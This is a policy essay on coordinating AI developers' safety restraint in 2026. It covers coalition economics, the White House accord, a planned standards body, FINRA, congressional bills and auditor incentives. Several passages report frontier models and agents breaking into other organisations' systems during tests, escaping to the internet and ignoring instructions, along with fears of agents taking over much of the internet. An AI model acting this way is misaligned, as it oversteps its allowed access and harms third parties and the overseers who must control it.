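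Three firms achieve gains of $210 million, half of what six could, and the outsiders collect $180 million of that. Even three may never get started, because a firm gains nothing by joining an empty coalition. A clause that delayed the duties until three firms had signed would solve that. A clause that cancelled the agreement unless all six took part might not stop firms from leaving. Any departure would be supposed to end everyone's restraint, but the other five would each net $50 million by continuing, so the leaver could expect them to drop the clause.

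Once every firm has joined, none will leave if leaving costs it more than $30 million, through something such as a fine, lost customers or worse loan terms. But a charge for leaving doesn't attract firms that never joined. A members-only benefit worth more than $30 million both attracts firms and keeps them, because it outweighs what they would gain by staying out or leaving.

These results depend on several assumptions:

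- **The firms are identical.** In practice, some would lose far more than others by delaying a model.
- **They decide once.** Real developers face the same choice with every new model and can punish a defector later, which might keep a larger group together.
- **Everyone can see who is restraining itself.** Otherwise a firm could stay in the coalition and cheat.
- **Outsiders do not speed up.** If they used the delay to take the members' customers, restraint would cost more than $50 million.
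- **Each firm's restraint is worth the same amount.** If a single careless developer could cause the disaster, restraint by five firms might achieve little until the sixth joined. Each firm's departure would then ruin the agreement, so all six would have more reason to stay.
- **Only the firms' gains count.** The public would benefit too, so the social loss from stopping at three members is larger than the table shows.

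### What helps a coalition and what weakens it

With the same costs and benefits, the stable group stays at three firms however many are in the industry, so it covers half of an industry of six but only a tenth of an industry of thirty. Members of a small group can also monitor one another more easily. If Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier, as Alberto claims in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an agreement among very few companies could cover much of the danger.

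A recent shock makes developers value safety more. Between 21 July and 18 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Nolan reported that some people in the industry attributed that summer's training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic to an open letter from AI companies' employees calling for slower development. In the model, a shock that raised the value of each firm's restraint from $20 million to $30 million would reduce the gain from leaving from $30 million to $20 million, so a milder penalty could keep all six firms from leaving. The effect probably fades, which is a reason to agree on members' duties while people still remember the shock.

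Developers will also accept more if they expect the failure of self-regulation to lead to a strict law. If one firm's departure would trigger a law costing every firm $40 million, leaving would no longer be profitable. In September 2026 that threat came mainly from the states. Fladgate described an order by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that gave experts two months to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. President Trump, by contrast, promised that the federal government would not limit AI development.

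Members are more likely to stay if they can check that the others are complying. Anthropic has argued that a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could credibly show they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. But openness about progress might make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build a powerful AI. The danger increased as the teams knew more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to skimp on safety. A joint body should therefore let members verify one another's safety work without showing them how close a rival's next model is.

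Reserving benefits for members is the most direct remedy for free riding, but some benefits are dangerous to withhold. Refusing to warn a non-member about a serious vulnerability would punish the company by putting the public at risk. Computing time, a recognised certificate or a seat on the committee that writes the tests would be safer rewards.

A large lead works against a coalition because the leader has the most to lose by slowing down. Suppose restraint would cost one firm $150 million instead of $50 million. Even if all six firms took part, it would have a net loss of $30 million, so it would prefer no agreement. Trump applied similar reasoning to cooperation with China: "we’re leading. Why would I want to do anything?" However, a company that is far ahead can delay for a few weeks without falling behind.

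Rivals abroad weaken the case for restraint if they continue work that members delay. Suppose they reduce the value of each member's restraint from $20 million to $12 million. Restraint would then need five members to pay off, instead of three, and the gain from leaving would rise to $38 million. An agreement with China would help, but the prospects looked poor in September. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping, China's president, dismissed the call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to protect the American lead during a slowdown by restricting China's access to advanced chips and preventing model theft.

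Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create a similar difficulty. Once a developer has released one, it cannot recall the copies or monitor their use. If an open model already gives useful help to someone planning a cyberattack, delaying a closed model with the same ability achieves little. Delay is still useful when no open model has the ability yet, and for preventing accidents inside a developer's laboratory.

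Secrecy makes promises hard to verify and hides accidents that might persuade others to join. Google's model broke into three companies in May 2026, but Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. A joint body that relied on members to report incidents would not have learned of the break-ins for four months.

### The calls for a slowdown and the replies

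*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry in mid-September to improve its models' capabilities more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time for safety work.

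His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
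3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed immediately to the first step, verification, but did not promise to limit its pace regardless of what others did. This fits the model, in which a firm that slows down alone loses money. Starting with verification also makes sense because developers will be reluctant to slow down if they cannot tell whether their rivals have too.

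Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, but they did not all commit to the same thing. Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators. Musk at first replied only "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* adds that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That is a much weaker restraint, because the attack on Hugging Face took place during a test and withholding the model from customers would not have prevented it.

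Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that each developer already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). He said that customers do not want agents that ignore their instructions and that companies face "significant" liability for harm. He predicted that any developer neglecting alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, would fall behind. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security without asking anyone else to wait. Zuckerberg also wanted more independent evaluators and a greater variety of them (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He said that Meta was putting most of its computing power into products for people instead of racing towards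 recursive self-improvement, and that others could do the same.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He considers warnings of human extinction unscientific and opposes new regulation, partly because he thinks it would help Chinese competitors. But he also thinks a laboratory that can't contain its experiments should shut down rather than ship an unsafe product, according to Fladgate's account of a *New York Times* interview.

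Zuckerberg in effect argues that the model's numbers are wrong. If restraint also earned a firm $30 million through customers' trust and avoided lawsuits, it would pay for itself even if no other firm took part, and nobody would need a coalition. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as an agent that deletes their files. It is less convincing for a catastrophe that mostly hurts people who are not customers, because a company cannot lose more than it owns and customers cannot easily judge a small risk of disaster. Meta's own record is mixed. The company delayed Muse on its own, but in August it disclosed that Muse had reached the internet and broken into another company during a test by an outside firm. Meta blamed the incident on a misconfiguration.

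Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run provides some evidence for both sides. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the run by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic would use the time to improve alignment and make the model's weights harder to steal, and might extend the delay if it made too little progress. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

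Zuckerberg could reply that this is what he recommends, since a company saw a problem and acted without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, which suggests that investors did not mind, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially after a weekend of rumours that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption. Amodei called the delays costly.

Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days between building a much stronger model and using it to develop the next one. Acting alone, Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. The shorter wait supports his case for coordination, because Anthropic seems willing to restrain itself a little by choice but wants rivals to face the same rules before it does much more.

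Some critics doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not consider an earlier proposal by the company a genuine call to do so. Amodei answers that a leading developer can improve the whole industry by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few had done so, he wrote, those companies became more interested in the practice. This would give developers the sort of private reward for restraint that Olson had in mind. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that Anthropic's example also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate,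 so he thinks spreading them does not make up for encouraging the race.

### The White House accord as a test

The companies that disagreed about slowing down did manage to sign one document together. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company promised four layers of control:

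1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit (2026) pointed out. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law later.

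On 3 December the signatories met members of the administration's AI task force, which had adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). CNA (2026) listed the deadlines they agreed on. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. That is also the target date for the board committees' reviews.

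The companies will coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). Two of the Forum's six members, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign the accord, while Nvidia and SpaceX signed it without being members. Unless the Forum admits Nvidia and SpaceX or gives them a formal role, a third of the signatories will have no vote in the body coordinating their promises.

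| Condition | The accord in early December 2026 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Six signatories | Helps |
| Recent shock | Four signatories had disclosed break-ins by their models | Helps for now |
| Threat of regulation | Weak from the president, stronger from California | Mixed |
| Visible compliance | Public deadlines, but no duty to publish audit results | Mostly hurts |
| Benefits for members only | Good publicity, and little else | Hurts |
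| Large lead | Two signatories may have pulled ahead of the rest | Hurts |
| Rivals abroad | No foreign company signed | Hurts |
| Open-weight models | No specific duties | Hurts |
| Secrecy | Audit reports go to each company's own board | Hurts |

The accord does well on the conditions that help companies sign but badly on those that would make them comply. The voluntary commitments that the Biden administration published in July 2023 followed roughly the same pattern. Sixteen companies eventually signed. By mid-2024 companies had made progress on attacking their own models to find flaws and on cybersecurity, but less on publicly reporting their models' capabilities. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that after the 2024 election only some signatories explicitly said they would keep their promises, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

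The American chemical industry set up a programme called Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members did during a period when the programme had no effective penalties. Companies could apparently benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

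#### Does wide membership mean weak duties?

Barrett found that a self-enforcing treaty could attract many countries only when full cooperation would achieve little more than each country acting alone. A similar trade-off can arise in the six-firm model. Suppose the firms agree to a duty with a tenth of the original cost and benefit. Restraint costs a firm $5 million and gives every firm $2 million per restrained member, so a firm gains $3 million by leaving. If leaving also brought bad publicity that cost the firm $4 million, all six would stay. But together they would gain $42 million, compared with $210 million when three firms accept the full duty.

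Weak duties are not always the worse choice. If leaving cost $10 million, all six firms could sustain a duty of almost one-third strength and gain nearly $140 million. At half strength they would match the three strict firms, but only if leaving cost more than $15 million. Someone choosing between a broad accord and a small, demanding club therefore needs to estimate how much a company would lose by leaving.

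The accord's broad membership probably weakened its duties. Zuckerberg, who had rejected a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier, called it "a significant positive step" in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Zuckerberg and Huang would presumably have refused to sign a promise to delay models, and the accord contains none. The companies had already taken or promised some of its measures, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

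Trump's opposition to restrictions on AI may also explain why the text was not stronger, since he might have blocked tougher terms even if only Anthropic and OpenAI had taken part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now plan a separate standards body. If these three willing companies accept duties that the six did not, that will suggest that the wider membership prevented a stronger text.

An agreement can have both wide membership and strong duties if those outside it lose enough. Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) attributes much of the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, to its restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out. Every country eventually joined. Large customers could put similar pressure on AI developers by buying only from companies that had passed a common audit.

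Nothing comparable supports the accord yet. Hiring an auditor is fairly cheap, and it will be easy to check whether each company has done so by the 31 December deadline. A harder test will come when an auditor reports a serious problem shortly before a profitable release. Under the present terms, the public might never learn of that report.

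## Governing the body and paying its testers

Under the White House accord, each company is to choose and pay its own auditor, and it may keep the report private. A joint body could do all of this differently. Its founders have to decide who may join, who votes, who writes the tests, who sees the results, what happens after a failed test and whom the body may expel. These questions are easier to settle before rivals have signed, because afterwards each has a position to protect.

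### Six decisions for the founders

A joint body can select members by the capability of their models, their safety record, or both. The Frontier Model Forum considers both, and applicants must show a record of safety work. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and was then its chief executive, proposed using capability alone in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026. Any organisation whose model reached certain benchmark scores would count as a "Frontier Lab", whatever its country and whether or not it releases its weights. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. Capability seems the better criterion, because a body that requires a good safety record shuts out the careless developers whose work most needs checking. But someone other than the members has to set the qualifying scores, because a committee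 of rivals could set them just above a competitor's level to keep it out, or just below to burden it with tests.

Voting rules determine how strict the standards can be. Each of the Forum's six members has one board seat. If a new standard needed all six votes, the least willing company would decide how strict it was, and under simple majority voting any three could block it. Hassabis wants most directors to be independent, with winners of the Turing Award (the top prize in computer science) and other experts alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

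Suppose a hypothetical board has 13 directors: seven independents, four from developers, one from government and one from the open-source community. The seven independents can pass a standard over everyone else's objections, but only if they all agree. If the government and open-source directors side with the developers, they need just one independent vote to win, so who appoints the independents matters a great deal. Control of the money also matters, since companies that lose a vote can later cut the budget. A charter can protect the budget by fixing members' fees for several years, and protect the independents' selection by giving appointments to a committee that excludes members' employees.

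Developers know the most about their models' weaknesses, so they can help write good tests, but they shouldn't hold the answers. Hassabis would let them help at first. Later the body would develop enough expertise to write its own secret tests and replace outdated ones, perhaps every quarter. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, likewise want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming results on measures the company selected. Members could propose subjects for testing without seeing the questions.

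Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Each finding would expire once its assumptions no longer held, because a change to a model can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. Even a short public summary should name the version tested, the tests, the outcome and whether the developer released the model anyway. Outsiders need that last item to tell whether the developer fixed a problem or ignored it.

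Automatic penalties for a failed test would punish some developers of safe models, because tests produce false alarms. If a safe model has a 2% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it will fail at least one about a third of the time (1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33). If the body repeated every failed test and counted only a second failure, that would happen less than 1% of the time. But a test that catches a real danger 90% of the time would catch it only 81% of the time if two failures were required. A more sensible rule would delay the release after a first failure while testers investigate. Hassabis proposes that developers submit models up to 30 days before release, which is long enough to repeat a test but probably too short to retrain a model.

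Expulsion is an odd punishment in a voluntary body, because the expelled company no longer has to pay or answer questions, and it keeps its customers. In the six-firm example above, a firm gained $30 million by leaving an agreement on restraint, so expulsion would reward it unless membership brought benefits worth more than that. A body should have milder penalties to use first, such as publishing the breach, suspending the member's vote or withdrawing a certificate that customers ask for. A panel that includes no employees of member companies should make these decisions, because a company that votes to exclude a competitor will look self-interested.

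### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The most ambitious current plan grew out of a dispute with the US government. In June 2026 the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic negotiated for two and a half weeks to release them, with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI tried to avoid the same treatment by initially limiting GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call". He had already spent months describing his idea to the administration, other developers and European officials. He published it on 14 July and hoped the new body would be operating before the end of the year.

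Hassabis proposed a federally supervised organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests related to national security. Developers would submit their models voluntarily until the tests had proved reliable. After that, a model would have to pass before its developer could offer it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown. The testing requirement would apply to foreign companies that want American customers but, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *A FINRA for AI?*, not to a model that a foreign government built for its own military.

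The idea was popular at first. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, Altman and Musk called it thoughtful, and even David Sacks, who generally opposes regulating technology, saw merit in it as an alternative to direct government control. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that from its first day could block a release. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Kahn that he understood the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a clear timetable for making it mandatory.

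Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a version of the plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Officials drafted an executive order, but it failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). An article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Huang. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

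The three companies were discussing a body of their own even before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* revealed that they meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As 李 summarises the plan, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would:

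- support outside testing of models before deployment
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how developers should carry out promises they have already made
- accredit auditors

The working group discussed well-known people from both parties for chief executive and chair. They included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden, along with former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat reported that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, but some others on the list had apparently heard nothing.

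The candidates for scientific adviser know the field well, but each has a possible conflict of interest. Beth Barnes founded and runs METR, an evaluator that might apply to the authority for accreditation. Paul Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests models. Almost anyone qualified will have similar ties. The authority could still appoint such people if they took no part in decisions about their own organisations.

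The working group had not decided whether the authority would run its own tests, or how it would divide the work with CAISI. It had not settled the membership rules either, although it did not expect Meta and many open-source developers to face evaluation in the first round. Nobody had explained how the authority would enforce anything. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation, which may not solve the problem.

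Press accounts conflict on whether the authority now exists, so the companies' own statements are a better guide. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Hassabis called it a "proposal" in a post on 12 September. None of the three companies appears to have announced a launch, a charter or a chief executive by early December 2026. The signatories of the White House accord are also coordinating their work through the Frontier Model Forum, which would be odd if the authority were already running. The authority is therefore best treated as a plan, though it may still meet its deadline.

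### What a voluntary body lacks compared with FINRA

The founders' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. It also licenses securities professionals, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its members fund it through fees. An AI body could copy FINRA fairly closely in those respects, but most of FINRA's power comes from federal law and from its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

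| Power | FINRA | A voluntary AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Making companies join | Federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join | A developer can stay out |
| Writing binding rules | Most rules take effect once the SEC approves them | Rules bind only companies that sign a contract |
| Obtaining evidence | It can demand documents and testimony, and can bar people who refuse | It gets the access that members agreed to give |
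| Punishing members | It can fine, suspend or expel them, and expulsion can end a broker's business | It can use the penalties in the contract, but a member can leave |
| Answering for mistakes | Members can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court | Members can use arbitration or sue for breach of contract |

A contract could fill part of the gap. Members could promise to open their records, pay fines from money deposited in advance and give two years' notice before leaving. These terms might bind companies that had already joined, but they cannot bind a developer that never signs. The public would also have no supervisor to complain to if the members agreed to be lenient with one another.

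The history of FINRA gives some support to starting voluntarily. In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to form associations under SEC supervision, and FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, registered the following year. Brokers could choose whether to join, but staying out was expensive because members could refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another. Congress did not make membership compulsory until 1983, so the association spent more than four decades in something like the first phase of Hassabis's plan. But during that time it had a statute, a government supervisor and a valuable members-only benefit, none of which the planned AI authority has yet.

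The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission both have explicit legal authority to supervise self-regulatory organisations, although Kahn describes the SEC as the only federal agency that has it. The Commission supervises one such organisation for futures traders. Neither agency's statute was written for AI developers, so giving an AI body comparable powers would almost certainly require a new law, not just an executive order.

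Legal powers do not guarantee strict enforcement either. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokers would rather pay one occasionally than spend what compliance requires. FINRA also gained the power to label risky firms "restricted" to warn investors. According to a study by SLCG Economic Consulting that Kahn cites, FINRA labelled no firms in the first year, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG advises firms that litigate over securities, so it has some interest in finding fault. Still, an AI body with fewer powers and only a few members, each paying a large part of its budget, would face stronger pressure to be lenient.

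Courts may also limit how a private regulator uses its powers. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC could review the decision. The judges were concerned that a private organisation could put a company out of business without any government check. An AI body that gained the power to keep models off the market would presumably face the same objection.

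### What three bills in Congress would add

Critics of self-regulation want the government, not AI companies, to set binding standards. On 16 September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups urged the Senate to give the government that power and to make independent audits mandatory, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Three bills would go some way towards this. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

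| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Rep. Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside companies |
| Main duty | Audits and disclosure, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before a model's release | Government safety standards, before internal use as well as release |

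The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, shows how close a law could come to the planned authority. It set duties that grew with a developer's size.

The duties included risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. A new under secretary of commerce would license the organisations that assess developers, and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's work over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets the same thresholds for a catastrophe as California's law. Under such a law, the government would take over accrediting auditors, one of the main jobs planned for the authority.

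The original bill would also have stopped states from adding their own duties. Trahan's revision drops that provision and adds audits of recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. Trahan published a summary on 19 November but had not released the text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

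MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, a requirement Hassabis left for later. SAFE AI goes furthest. It would cover models that only a developer's own staff use. This matters because the break-ins of summer 2026 happened during tests, so a check 30 days before release might have come too late to prevent them. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, so CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Hashim and colleagues call SAFE AI the strongest of the three but object that most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect. The commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately.

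None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. SAFE AI is still a discussion draft, and Schiff introduced MONITOR only on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress, but Trump can veto what they pass. A joint body would still be useful under any of the three, because regulators will need tests and the developers' experts could help write them. For at least the next few months, however, the authority would have to work without a law supporting it.

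### Self-regulation without sanctions in the chemical industry

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which its American trade association adopted at the end of the 1980s, had rules but no real penalties. Every member had to sign up to principles and adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. During the programme's first decade, members reported on their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association apparently expelled nobody for falling short.

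In the study mentioned earlier, Andrew King and Michael Lenox followed about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions, as reported in a federal register, by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected for a facility of its size and industry. On this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members, and the difference was statistically significant. Companies with higher emissions for their sector were also more likely to take part.

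Companies were not assigned to the programme at random, so some of the gap could reflect the kind of company that joined. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data up to 2001. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Their correction depends on statistical assumptions that readers may dispute.

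These results are relevant to Hassabis's hope that developers will want to be called a Frontier Lab for the prestige. Prestige attracts members whether or not they do the work, and if nobody checks, a careless company gains the most from it. The AI industry has two advantages here. Its handful of developers can watch one another more easily than scores of chemical companies could, and a shared test gives a clearer result than a report on management practices. The chemical association later required outside certification. An AI body could require it from the start and publish each member's results by name.

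### Dividing the cost

How the body is funded affects who joins and how independent it can be. Suppose six developers jointly fund its annual budget of $120 million. Their AI revenues are $60 billion, $40 billion, $30 billion, $15 billion, $4 billion and $1 billion. They use different amounts of computing power and together submit 20 models a year. All payments are in millions of dollars.

| Developer | Equal fee | Levy on revenue | Levy on computing | Fee per test |
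|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 48 | 36 | 36 |
| B | 20 | 32 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 24 | 18 | 24 |
| D | 20 | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| E | 20 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 12 |
| F | 20 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 6 |

Equal fees are simple and give no company a special claim to influence. But they cost F 2% of its revenue and A only 0.03%, which would keep small developers out and strengthen the complaint that the body is a cartel of large ones. A levy on revenue avoids that problem, but A would then provide 40% of the budget and could threaten to leave. Members would also have to agree on what counts as AI revenue, which is hard to define for a company like Google that builds AI into its search engine and advertising.

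A levy on computing probably follows risk more closely, since developers use the most computing to train their most capable models. It would charge D twice as much as the revenue levy does, which seems fair if D is training heavily and selling little. The figures are commercial secrets, though, so an outside accountant would have to collect them. The levy would also undercharge a developer that built a dangerous model with little computing.

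Charging $6 million per test makes companies pay for what they use, but it discourages testing, which the body exists to encourage. A developer unsure whether an updated model needs testing would save $6 million by deciding that it does not. Charging for each use also makes little economic sense because most of the cost of a test comes from building it, as the Zero Energy network showed.

A mixed formula avoids the worst of these problems. If the body collects a share *a* of its budget *B* equally from *n* members and the rest in proportion to revenue, a member with revenue *r* out of a total *R* pays *aB*/*n* + (1 − *a*)*Br*/*R*. With *a* set at 20%, F pays $4.6 million and A pays $42.4 million. The founders could cap any member's contribution at a quarter of the budget and spread the excess over the others. They should also build a reserve, because if contributions were based on revenue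 alone, A's departure would cut the budget from $120 million to $72 million.

Financial regulation offers precedents. FINRA charges brokers fees based on their revenue, staff numbers and trading. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies, gets most of its money from a levy that depends mainly on those companies' market value. Payment is compulsory in both cases, so a company cannot withhold its fee because it dislikes a decision.

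### Who should choose and pay the auditor

An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits has a reason to please that company. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, a state in western India. The law there already required certain plants to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the state's pollution regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year trial in which they randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system.

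The new system made several changes at once. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings had been accurate. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common kind of air pollution. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the plants that had polluted most made the largest cuts. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and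 reported more honestly under the new one, so the problem was their incentives, not their skill.

The analogy with AI has limits:

- **The trial tested a package.** It cannot show how much central payment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the bonus for accuracy.
- **Pollution is easier to measure.** An engineer can put another probe in the same chimney. Two competent teams may reach different conclusions about whether a model would deceive its users.
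- **There were many plants and auditors.** A random draw among a few AI evaluators could assign a cybersecurity specialist to judge a biological risk.
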